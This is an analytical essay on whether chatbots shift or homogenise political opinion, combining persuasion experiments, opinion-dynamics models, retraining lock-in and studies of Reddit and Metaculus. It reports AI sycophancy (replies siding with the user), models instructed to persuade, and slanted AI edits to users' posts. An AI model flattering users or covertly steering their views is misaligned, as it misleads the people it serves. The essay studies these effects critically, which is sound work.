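It also describes the moment just after a conversation. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Five weeks later, 57 per cent of the initial shift remained on an index of three questions about immigrants' benefits. On the question about fees alone, support had first risen by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 of those points remained. That is 38 per cent, close to what the other follow-up studies found. If 40 per cent remains, a pull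 weight of 0.2 falls to 0.08 a month later.

Repeated use counteracts fading. If people talk to the AI once a month for a year and each shift keeps fading at the same rate, then a month after the last conversation they are about 12 per cent of the way from their original view to the AI's position. If the 40 per cent of each shift that survives the first month is permanent, they are 63 per cent of the way there.

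| Case | Effective *w* | Average moves (8% / 50% use it) | Spread falls (8% / 50% use it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after one conversation | 0.20 | 0.16 / 1.0 points | 1.4% / 9% |
| A month later, 40% remaining | 0.08 | 0.06 / 0.4 | 0.6% / 4% |
| Weak pull, just after | 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.25 | 0.4% / 2.5% |
| Firm opinions, just after | 0.03 | 0.02 / 0.15 | 0.2% / 1.5% |
| Monthly for a year, fading continues | 0.12 | 0.09 / 0.6 | 0.9% / 6% |
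| Monthly for a year, remainder permanent | 0.63 | 0.5 / 3.2 | 3% / 24% |

The last two rows assume the same first conversation and the same result a month later, but the shift in the average differs by a factor of five. Research into what happens after the first month would therefore be more useful than another precise estimate of the immediate effect. However, the final row assumes much more use than at present. It requires half of a population to raise one issue with an AI every month, while only 8 per cent of Americans were asking about an election three weeks away.

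The table also assumes that everyone has the same pull weight. If the people who ask most about politics have the firmest opinions, as the usage figures suggest, the true shift from deliberate use is smaller than an average pull weight implies. The calculation also leaves out anything users pass on to other people, which could make the shift larger.

### What the chatbot replaces

Time spent with a chatbot often replaces time spent with another source that also had a pull on the person's views. If someone switches from looking things up on a website at position 40 to asking a chatbot at 40 with the same pull weight, nothing changes. If the website was at 35, the switch moves the person to the right, even though the chatbot leans left.

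The effect on the spread of views depends on how varied the old sources were. Suppose one person at 25 reads a newspaper at 10, and another at 75 reads one at 90. With a pull weight of 0.2, the newspapers take them to 22 and 78, which is 56 points apart. If both switch to a chatbot at 40, they end up at 28 and 68, which is 40 points apart. A calculation that ignored the newspapers would put the narrowing at 10 points (from 50 to 40) instead of 16 (from 56 to 40). Displacement can shrink a directional shift while increasing homogenisation.

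For now, chatbots mostly seem to supplement other sources. In the Reuters Institute survey, people who used chatbots for news most commonly asked follow-up questions, and most of the Americans in the election survey were checking things they had heard elsewhere. Local politics may be an exception. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), voters said they rely on chatbots for minor offices, which get little news coverage. In those races, voters have almost no other information for a chatbot to replace and are unlikely to have firm opinions about the candidates, so its influence could be close to full strength.

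### What happened when people changed their feeds

An experiment on social media helps test whether shifts of this size are realistic. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to one of two feeds for seven weeks, as they report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026). One feed showed posts from followed accounts in chronological order. The other was X's algorithmic feed, which adds posts from other accounts and reorders everything. The algorithmic feed contained about 20 per cent more conservative posts and 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed.

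Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations to the right. For instance, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party identification and feelings about the opposing party did not change.

On the scale used above, 0.12 standard deviations is 3 points. The users in the worked cases moved 2 points, so a pull weight of 0.2 with an AI at 40 amounts to about two-thirds of the influence that X's algorithm had in seven weeks. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't confirm it, because a chatbot mostly answers what people ask, while a feed shows them posts chosen for them. The participants were also active X users, and Gauthier and colleagues expect smaller effects on occasional users.

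Experiments on Meta's platforms had found no comparable effect. During the 2020 election, Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or polarisation.

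The X experiment suggests why. Switching the algorithm off had no effect there either. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off. A study that removes an algorithm from people who have used it for years may therefore find no effect even if the algorithm changed their views when they first started using it. Gauthier and colleagues can't exclude another explanation. Only 24 per cent of participants had been using the chronological feed, and people who choose that feed may react differently from those who don't.

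An experiment that tried to measure chatbots' influence by taking ChatGPT away from regular users for two months could produce the same misleading null result. It would be better to give a chatbot to people who have never used one. About half of American adults still haven't, though they are older than average and most say they have little interest. Chatbots' effects might fade faster than X's did, because chatbots have no list of followed accounts to preserve an earlier influence.

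Social media also reaches more people as a news source. According to the Pew Research Center newsletter issue *What is your civic personality?*, 58 per cent of American adults call social media an important way to keep up with news, and 13 per cent call it the most important.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Advertising is the other obvious benchmark, because campaigns already spend heavily on it. Chen and colleagues compared versions of Claude released in 2024 and early 2025 with a persuasive video and with real campaign advertisements, and found no advantage for Claude.

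Newer models did better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments, with 19,145 participants in total, on seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the first, conversations with four of the models raised support for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. On the minimum wage, the models raised opposition to an increase by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. The minimum wage comparison is less reliable because a fault left the advertisement's video blank, so the researchers adapted a figure from their earlier study.

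The researchers instructed these models to persuade, so the results are an upper bound for default output. Participants also had to focus on whatever the researchers gave them. To estimate how much this matters, Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive on YouTube. The median answer was 14 per cent, with a range of 1 to 60 per cent. The same reduction would cut a pull weight of 0.2 to about 0.03. That reduction is probably too large for someone who has typed a question and wants the answer, but it may be about right for someone scrolling past an AI summary.

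### Does the difficulty of reaching people apply?

Chen and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to mass persuasion by chatbot is getting people to talk to one. A voter has to receive a message before accepting it, and most laboratory studies skip the first step. They tested that step by buying advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat. About $200 of advertising produced 55 conversations. When they offered a dollar for taking part, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (less than 1 per cent) wrote at least two messages.

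From these figures they estimate that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for video advertising, but would be much harder to expand. The cost comparison favours chatbots because it assumes that they keep their full experimental effect in real life while advertisements keep 1 per cent of theirs, the lowest of the experts' estimates. At the experts' median estimate of 14 per cent, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

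Their conclusion is sound for a campaign that builds a chatbot and has to find an audience for it, but it largely doesn't apply to an assistant that people already use, because they start conversations without being paid to. About a quarter of American adults use a chatbot every day, and even the 8 per cent who asked about the election amount to roughly 21 million people. Chen and colleagues themselves expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots.

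Exposure is still limited by how seldom people bring up politics and by how the assistant responds when they do. The developer controls that response. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who uses ChatGPT for meal planning and job hunting, told NPR that he spent hours one September evening going through his whole ballot with it. He said it had declined to help when he raised politics before. A campaign would have had to buy his attention, but a change in ChatGPT's behaviour may have been enough to make this conversation possible.

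## Can small shifts grow through social networks and retraining?

Small shifts can grow in mathematical models. If people keep adjusting their opinions to one another's, an AI that supplies 2 per cent of the influence on each person can end up determining 17 per cent of the average opinion. If developers keep retraining an AI on what its users think, opinions can converge even when the AI has no leaning of its own. Both results depend on how firmly people hold their original views and how much weight they give the AI, and nobody has measured either across a whole population.

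### How conversation multiplies a small pull

The calculations so far have left out conversation between people. Someone whose view a chatbot has shifted talks to friends, who shift a little themselves and then influence others, including the person who started it. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published the standard model of this process in 1990. In their model, each person has an innate view and in each round forms a new opinion by averaging that view with the opinions of the people around them. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) explains that modellers usually take the innate view to be the person's starting opinion, which reflects earlier influences.

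Now add an AI with a fixed position *a*. Suppose everyone hears everyone, and each person gives weight *s* to their innate view, *w* to the AI and the rest to the current average opinion:

new view = *s* × innate view + (1 − *s* − *w*) × current average + *w* × *a*

Averaging this over the population gives:

new average = *s* × innate average + (1 − *s* − *w*) × current average + *w* × *a*

Opinion settles when the new average equals the current one. Solving for that value gives:

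long-run average = (*s* × innate average + *w* × *a*) / (*s* + *w*)

With *s* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.02, the AI's share of the result is 0.02 / 0.12, or about 17 per cent. If the innate average is 50 and the AI is at 40, the average falls by 0.2 points in the first round and by 1.7 in total over the long run. The weight given to other people drops out of the formula because they only pass on opinions that came from somewhere else.

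A population would have an average weight of 0.02 if 10 per cent of people used an AI with a pull weight of 0.2 and the rest ignored it. But the model assumes that those users consult the AI about the same issue in every round, as regularly as they hear from other people, which few people do at present. Covering 90 per cent of the distance also takes about 18 rounds, and the model doesn't specify whether a round is a day or a year.

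The result is very sensitive to *s*. The table keeps *w* at 0.02 and the AI 10 points from the innate average.

| Weight on innate view (*s*) | AI's long-run share | Average moves by | Disagreement left, as a share of innate disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 29% | 2.9 points | 5% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 1.7 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 0.6 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 0.2 | 90% |

The last column is a reason to doubt the larger figures. In a population that amplifies the AI's pull eightfold, conversation has already removed nine-tenths of the disagreement. Real publics still disagree a great deal about immigration or abortion, so either people are more stubborn than the larger figures require or they don't all listen to each other.

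### When the average moves and the spread does not

In the long run, everyone in this model receives the same influence from the AI and from the average opinion. Only the innate part differs from person to person, so the standard deviation of opinion is *s* times the innate standard deviation, whatever the AI's weight. If innate views have a standard deviation of 25, the long-run figure is 2.5 with or without the AI. A network can therefore amplify a directional shift without the AI making opinions more alike.

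This is because the AI's weight replaces weight that was on other people, who were already pulling everyone towards a common average. If the AI replaced some of people's own judgement instead, *s* would fall from 0.1 to 0.08 and the long-run spread would fall by a fifth, to 2. The effect on the spread therefore depends on whether someone who asks a chatbot about the border would otherwise have asked a friend or worked it out alone.

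The result also depends on who talks to whom. Suppose the population is split into two equal camps, with innate averages of 30 and 70, whose members talk only to their own side. With the same weights and an AI at 40, the camps' averages end up at 31.7 and 65. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 33 because the AI is the only influence the camps share.

Real friendship networks are closer to the two camps than to a population where everyone hears everyone. *Friendship networks and political opinions* (Algan and Dalvit, 2019) used a natural experiment among students and found that six months of friendship reduced differences in political opinion by a quarter of the average difference. The effect was strong between students who started out similar and absent between those who started out far apart. A chatbot that people of all politics consult could therefore influence people on both sides of a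 divide that influence between friends doesn't cross.

### An AI between speaker and listener

An AI can also influence people who never consult it, by editing what others write to them. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave nine language models human-written arguments and Twitter posts on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to turn the arguments into posts or improve the existing posts, while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

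On most topics, the models' edits consistently shifted the texts in one direction, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The direction was mostly the same for models from different developers. A model's answers to direct questions correlated only moderately with its editing (0.41). On atheism, the models' answers were favourable but their edits tended to make posts less favourable, so an audit that only asks chatbots for their views could miss this kind of slant.

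The researchers then put such an editor into the Friedkin–Johnsen model, so that people react to the edited version of what others think. The AI behaves like an "invisible neighbor" with a fixed opinion whom everybody hears. They compared the long-run shift in average opinion with the one-off bias, which is the average change the AI would make by editing everyone's innate view once. If everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as they receive, the long-run shift is the one-off bias multiplied by:

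(1 − *s*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*e*)

Here *e* is how far the AI moves each text toward its own position, as a fraction of the distance between the two. For very light editing, the multiplier is close to (1 − *s*) / *s*, which is 9 when *s* is 0.1 and 2.3 when *s* is 0.3. There is no amplification when *s* is 0.5 or more.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated how AI edits to users' posts would affect opinion on part of the real Twitter network, with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million connections. The simulated edits followed the pattern they had measured in one of Google's Gemma models. When 60 per cent of users had the AI edit everything they posted, the long-run shift in opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was larger when users were less stubborn, and largest when innate opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

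Even a multiplier of 8.9 would turn a one-off bias of half a point into a shift of only about 4.5 points. By the formula above, a multiplier that large would require people to give their innate views a weight of only about 0.1, although the simulated edits were more complicated than the formula assumes. The network and the edits came from real data, but the researchers chose the level of stubbornness and the 60 per cent adoption rate. LinkedIn has since withdrawn its feature for improving users' posts, which it had offered for more than two years.

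The AI's position may not stay fixed for long enough either. Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested the instructions behind X's "Explain this post" button, which has Grok add context to a post. On 78 posts about abortion, Grok's claims backed pro-life posts an estimated 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones. When the researchers removed one of X's four guidelines, which invited Grok to challenge mainstream narratives, the bias was no longer statistically significant. A company can undo such a slant by deleting one guideline, and in the model the average would then drift back.

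### When the AI learns from its users

Retraining changes the result because the AI's position then follows the public's. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, modelled a platform that predicts each user's opinion perfectly and shows them matching content. In their model, this moves users' opinions closer together, whereas complete tailoring had no effect on anyone in the earlier arithmetic for tailored answers.

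Suppose a woman's innate view is 90, the average is 50, and talking to others halves her distance from the average, which moves her to 70. The platform measures her view as 70 and shows her content to match. If she gives that content half the weight and her innate view the other half, she begins the next round of conversation at 80 and ends it at 65. As the cycle repeats, she settles at about 63. People below the average move up in the same way.

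The average stays at 50 if everyone has equally many contacts and is equally easy to influence, but the spread shrinks. In this example, people end up a third as far from the average as their innate opinions, instead of half as far. If the platform's weight were 0.9, they would end up an eleventh as far, and all disagreement disappears as the weight approaches 1. A fixed AI, by contrast, moved the average without changing the spread. A recommendation feed matches this case better than today's chatbots, which seem far from it, since ChatGPT's memory barely changed its political answers in the Princeton audit.

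Agreement might be welcome if people agreed on the truth. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines a model in which people have no innate opinions anchoring them and would reach a consensus even without AI, so the AI affects only how accurate that consensus is. The AI pools everyone's beliefs into one answer and feeds it back to them. People belong to either a majority or a minority community and mostly listen to their own side.

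If the AI retrains quickly, practically no way of weighting the two communities in its training data reliably improves accuracy, because the AI keeps learning from beliefs it has just influenced. If it retrains slowly, some weightings help. If the majority is twice as large as the minority but supplies more than 80 per cent of the training data, the AI always makes the consensus less accurate. Using a separate AI for each topic, trained on the community that knows most about it, always improves accuracy in this model, provided that this community also relies on that AI the most.

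Slow updating causes a different problem when an assistant learns about one person. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models users who each have a personal AI that tracks their past values and pulls them back towards those values. In the model, people with such an assistant adapt more slowly when circumstances change. They may not notice, because they trust an assistant that agrees with them, and both can end up with values that no longer suit the new circumstances.

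### The Lock-in Hypothesis

The boldest claim about retraining is that it will lead whole populations to settle on false beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) supports this claim with a mathematical model, simulations and records of real conversations. "Lock-in" here refers to a population's beliefs, whereas MacAskill uses the term for the values of those in power.

In the model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the effect of immigration on wages. In every round, each person makes a new measurement with some random error, then tells an AI their current estimate and how confident they are. The AI combines these reports and announces the result. Each person then combines the AI's estimate with their own measurements using Bayes' theorem, which gives more weight to the more confident estimate.

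People mistakenly treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains what they told it. They therefore count their own evidence twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone, and they count it again.

Whether this echo grows or fades depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the fraction of each person's stated confidence that the AI accepts, and λ₂ the fraction of the AI's stated confidence that each person accepts. If *n* people each report one unit of confidence, each gets back *n*λ₁λ₂ units. If this product is above 1, old opinions gain weight exponentially while new measurements add only a steady amount. New evidence soon counts for almost nothing, and the group becomes certain of a wrong value. If the product is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the truth. With 100 people, lock-in occurs whenever λ₁ and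 λ₂ are both above 0.1.

Lock-in therefore happens only if the AI learns from its users and they trust it too much. If the AI learned nothing from them, λ₁ would be zero and the echo would stop. The echo would also fade if users discounted the AI's confidence heavily enough.

The threshold looks very easy to pass for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but this depends on how trust changes with group size. Suppose the AI treats all its users together as no more informative than one person. Then λ₁ is 1/*n*, the number of users cancels out, and lock-in occurs only if λ₂ is above 1, meaning people trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows.

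The theorem also doesn't establish how far the final belief is from the truth. The group locks onto a weighted average of everyone's early measurements, which could be very close to the truth if the group is large and people's errors are independent. The danger is much greater when errors are correlated, for example because everyone began with the same misleading news story. The model also omits fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users. Qiu and colleagues recognise that both work against lock-in.

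The simulations used 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano to play members of the public and another copy to play a trusted authority. The simulated people started with views from a Reddit debating forum on four subjects, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority read everyone's views and announced a summary, and the others revised their views in response. On all four subjects, views converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. Views on the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg averaged about 0.5 at the start and ended up around 0.9.

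Pure averaging can't turn a balanced population into an extreme one, so the drift probably came from how GPT-4.1 Nano summarises and revises opinions. Every participant was the same model, so each would have added to the drift. The researchers had also told the simulated people how much to trust the authority. The simulation shows that a loop of this kind can produce convergence, but real people vary much more and can ignore the summary.

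### Looking for the loop in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then analysed WildChat, a dataset of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They used a language model to extract concepts from 837,989 conversations and arranged the concepts in a tree, with specific ones branching from more general ones. Users' messages count as diverse if two concepts picked at random are usually far apart in the tree. The main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

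There was no general decline in diversity. Over the year it fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The more important test used the dates when the website switched to a newer version of the same model. If the new version had learned from more recent users, it might repeat their ideas back to them, and the trend in diversity should bend downwards at the switch. On the main measure, this happened at all three switches with enough data. Results on the other measures were less consistent. For the last GPT-3.5 Turbo switch, only two of the six measures showed a statistically significant fall. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for who they were and when they wrote, all six measures showed a fall, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall on the main measure was not.

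Even the clearest of these results would be indirect evidence of lock-in. WildChat contains what people typed to a chatbot, and a person who writes only about abortion might hold any view on it. A new version also differs from the old one in many ways besides its newer training data. If it were better at some tasks, people might bring it more of those tasks, and the diversity of their messages would fall without any feedback loop. With only three switches, other events around the same time could also have caused the bends.

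Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They suggest randomised experiments, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users. The WildChat data are a reason to run such experiments, but they don't show that political opinion has converged.

### Simulated people and real ones

Much of the research on AI and group opinion uses language models to simulate the public. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models the profiles of Reddit users and added a coordinated group of AI agents that argued against the majority. The share of simulated people opposed to capitalism rose by 33 percentage points, but opposition to feminism rose by only half a point. The agents were deliberately steering opinion, so even if the simulated people were realistic,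 these results would be an upper bound on the effect of AI's default output.

The outcome of a simulation of how opinions spread depends on which model plays the public and how stubborn the researchers make it. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports that most models playing people followed rules like Friedkin and Johnsen's fairly closely, but Mistral Large did not. In the simulations of *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), each model distorted the messages it passed on in its own way. These distortions built up into a confident but wrong consensus in populations that were easily swayed, but had much less effect in populations anchored to their first opinions.

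In a September 2026 experiment, *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues put real people and AI agents together in groups of 24. Over 40 rounds, randomly paired members described the same abstract shape, saw each other's descriptions and learned how similar the descriptions were. The researchers measured consensus as the average similarity between all the members' final descriptions.

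| AI agents among the 24 members | Strength of consensus |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 0.73 |

In groups with only a few agents, the agents adapted to the humans and helped them agree. With 8 or 12 agents, the humans and agents diverged. With 18, the group agreed again, but largely in the agents' terms. Groups with few agents described the shape with words like "rabbit" and "sit", while groups with many used words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical". Some of the drop in agreement with 8 or 12 agents is expected, because about half the pairs in those groups were a human and an agent.

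The agents had influence partly because they started with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. When the researchers used a weaker model in the groups with eight agents, it couldn't keep its wording consistent, and consensus recovered to 0.73.

People were less willing to adopt a description if they thought it came from an AI, but this reluctance disappeared in the groups with 18 agents. People in those groups were also less satisfied with the final description than people in groups with few agents, which suggests they were conforming more than they were convinced. That finding comes from very few people, since each of those groups had only six human members.

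None of the simulations above would have shown this reluctance or dissatisfaction. But people have no prior commitment to the name of a shape, and the game rewarded agreement. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, *s* was probably close to its minimum, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the same people would respond on abortion or immigration. It also made AI agents members of the group, while most people consult a chatbot privately.

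### Which numbers decide the outcome

Six quantities do most of the work in these models, and the evidence on all of them is thin.

| Quantity | Why it matters | Evidence from real people |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on innate views | A low weight multiplies any pull | Experiments on group discussion, but no estimate for a national public |
| Weight on the AI | Sets the size of the initial pull | Single sessions, often with a model under orders to persuade |
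| What the AI replaces | Replacing people's own judgement narrows the spread | None |
| Who listens to whom | A shared AI can narrow the gap between separate camps | Some, as in the study of students |
| How fast the AI learns from users | Fast retraining feeds its influence back | Developers keep most details secret |
| Trust in the AI compared with one's own evidence | Too much trust lets old errors grow | Surveys of general trust, which don't yield this number |

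The Friedkin–Johnsen model has better support than its rivals. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites a 2017 judgement that it was the only model of its kind tested in a sustained series of experiments on people. But a weight estimated from a group discussion may not apply to a country's years-long argument about immigration. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, distinguishes calibration (estimating a model's inputs from data) from validation (checking its predictions). Tsirtsis and colleagues calibrated one input, the slant of the edits, but nobody has validated the prediction that this slant grows as it spreads through a population.

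The innate views may not stay fixed either. If each generation took the long-run average of the one before as its starting point, an AI whose views never changed would have a share of 17 per cent after one generation, 31 per cent after two and 42 per cent after three. A commercial chatbot would probably not keep the same politics for that long, but the calculation shows that estimates of the AI's influence depend heavily on whether it can change people's innate views.

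Networks can also weaken or reverse a message's effect. Larson and Lewis (2024) point out that friends and family may support a persuaded person's new view, push back against it or adopt it themselves. During Argentina's 2023 election, Egorov, Guriev and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised information campaign that moved the voters it reached in the expected direction. But it indirectly moved other voters the opposite way, by enough that the campaign backfired overall. The averaging models above can't produce this result, because in them people only move towards what they hear.

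Researchers could adapt the design of the Argentine study to chatbots. They would give an AI assistant to a different share of residents in each of many districts, then survey the residents who did not receive one. If those residents' views moved towards the AI's position, and moved further where more of their neighbours used it, the network would be amplifying the AI's influence.

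## Has opinion converged since chatbots spread?

Nobody has shown that political opinions have become more alike since chatbots spread, and no study so far could have ruled it out. The evidence closest to whole populations is a newspaper's simulation, which points towards convergence, a study of Reddit, which points towards polarisation, and a study of forecasters, which found no detectable influence. Answering the question would require following the opinions of chatbot users and non-users over time, and none of the three did this.

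### A simulation that pulled everyone inwards

John Burn-Murdoch gives the most optimistic answer in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, March 2026). He used tens of thousands of survey responses about policy and political beliefs. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) identifies the dataset as the Cooperative Election Study. The organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch describes the rest of the method in UnHerd (2026). Language models played members of the public, half of them with opinions taken from the survey, and discussed politics with the main chatbots. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each simulated user's new opinion as 80 per cent of the old one plus 20 per cent of the chatbot's.

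Every chatbot pulled people away from the extremes. Grok drew them towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek drew them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. Most people would move slightly left or right depending on the product, and hardliners on both sides would move towards the centre. The result held when the chatbots knew the user's politics and after adjusting for which party's supporters use which product. Burn-Murdoch also found that chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines and autism. People who post on social media believe these theories more often than the public does.

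Rosen-Birch objects to nearly every step. The 20 per cent figure is supposedly based on the British persuasion experiments, but those tested models instructed to persuade, and they don't show that everyone moves a fifth of the way towards a chatbot's ordinary position. Many people are not open to persuasion on contested subjects at all. A language model playing a voter may also be easier to persuade than a real voter, because models tend to be agreeable.

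He is right about the 20 per cent. The persuasion experiments imply a pull weight of about 0.2 for people who began as opponents, and only under an assumption about where they started. His last objection, that Burn-Murdoch ignores sycophancy, is less fair, since the column reports a test of it. But a fixed blend gives an answer the same weight whether or not the user likes it, so it leaves out one way sycophancy could matter. People may accept arguments for their own side more readily than arguments against it, and if they do, even a balanced answer could push the two sides apart.

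The larger problem is that a fixed blend narrows opinion by construction. If a chatbot gives everyone the same answer, a pull weight of 0.2 cuts the standard deviation of opinion by a fifth, whatever that answer is. With opinions averaging 50, a chatbot at 0 would narrow them as much as one at 50, but it would also lower the average to 40. If the chatbot's answers vary, the spread still falls as long as they vary less than its users' opinions do.

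The analysis in effect tests where the chatbots stand. Hardliners on both sides can move towards each other only if the chatbots' answers lie between them, and apparently they do. This finding doesn't depend on the disputed 20 per cent weight, because a weight of 5 per cent would move everyone in the same direction by a quarter as much. But the size of the movement comes entirely from the assumed weight.

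In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, the standard deviation of opinion rose by about 0.1 points on a scale of 0 to 10 after people discussed policy with a chatbot, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls on the same questions. If opinions started with a standard deviation of about 3, a 20 per cent pull towards a common answer would have cut it by 0.6. The small rise is weak evidence that chatbots drive people apart, but it is better evidence that a single conversation doesn't pull them together by anything close to 20 per cent.

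### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) uses 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, from the three months on either side of ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. It compares them with the same months a year earlier.

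Wang and colleagues scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), using the vocabulary of the two parties in Congress in 2021. Republicans, for example, prefer "death tax" to "estate tax". Compared with the year before, liberal-leaning authors moved 0.003 to the left after the launch and conservative-leaning authors moved about 0.003 to the right. These shifts are tiny on a two-point scale, but most comments score very close to zero. According to the researchers, a shift of this size would move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30 per cent on its side. Over the same period, comments became less hostile.

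They attribute the polarisation to sycophancy. Replies that a detector classed as AI-written tended to side with the message they were answering more than human replies did. This reinforced shared views between people on the same side more than it softened disagreement between opponents.

The paper's own regression figures suggest that the main result could come from how the researchers selected authors. They classed authors as liberal or conservative by what those authors had written from June to November 2021. Anyone picked for an unusually liberal run of comments will tend to write less liberal ones afterwards, because part of the run was chance, an effect called regression to the mean. In the comparison year, the "before" months fell inside the selection period and the "after" months fell outside it, so both groups should have drifted towards the centre, and they did. The comparison is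 sound only if they stayed still. The middle column below adds the reported effect to the previous year's change.

| Authors | Change after 30 November 2021 | Change after ChatGPT's launch a year later | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative-leaning | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |
| Liberal-leaning, less active | +0.0084 | +0.0002 | −0.0082 |
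| Conservative-leaning, less active | −0.0073 | −0.0001 | +0.0072 |

Commenters' positions barely changed around the launch of ChatGPT. Nearly all of the reported polarisation comes from subtracting the previous year's drift towards the centre. Regression to the mean would also explain why the effect was about four times larger among less active commenters, whose averages are based on fewer comments and so vary more by chance. Wang and colleagues take the difference as a sign that these commenters relied more on ChatGPT.

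They checked whether the effect appeared at false launch dates and found no polarisation. That result is only weak reassurance for the dates six months and a year earlier, because regression to the mean would produce the opposite pattern there. A false date three weeks before the real one is a better test, though its value depends on which weeks it covered. A new analysis that classed commenters by what they wrote before both periods would settle the question.

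The milder tone is more likely to be real, but ChatGPT may not have caused it. Hostility fell most, relative to the year before, among the most active authors, whose writing showed the fewest signs of AI. The midterm elections were on 8 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT launched, and there were none the previous autumn, so hostility may have fallen because the campaign had ended.

The finding about echoing replies doesn't depend on the comparison between years, so it still stands. But it relies on a detector that makes mistakes and a score based on vocabulary. A reply that repeats "death tax" to dispute it would count as conservative, and chatbots often restate what they are answering.

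### Have forecasters picked up AI's mistakes?

It is hard to tell whether people's political opinions follow a chatbot or the facts, because political questions seldom have a right answer. Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, so Spiro (2026) used them in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which reports three studies of Metaculus, a website that combines people's estimates of the chances of future events into a crowd forecast.

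The first study tested whether different models make the same mistakes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, but leaving out the 154 questions where this seemed most likely barely changed the figure (0.78). All three models also tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen.

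The worry about common influence depends on rival products making correlated errors. These models do, but the correlation of 0.77 probably exaggerates how alike they are. Spiro calculates an error by subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the forecast, so a surprising outcome produces a large error for everyone. Two people who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any source or bias. Spiro compares 0.77 with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, taken from earlier research. Individual Metaculus users answering the same 568 questions would be a fairer comparison.

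The second study tested whether the models had influenced people. It compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first from February 2023 onwards, on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts, but it had also moved towards the truth, as one would expect when news comes in, and the two often lay in the same direction. After allowing for this, Spiro estimated that the crowd had moved a further 2.3 per cent of the distance to the models' forecasts. The margin of error runs from 2.7 per cent away from the models to 7.3 per cent towards them, so the result is compatible with no influence.

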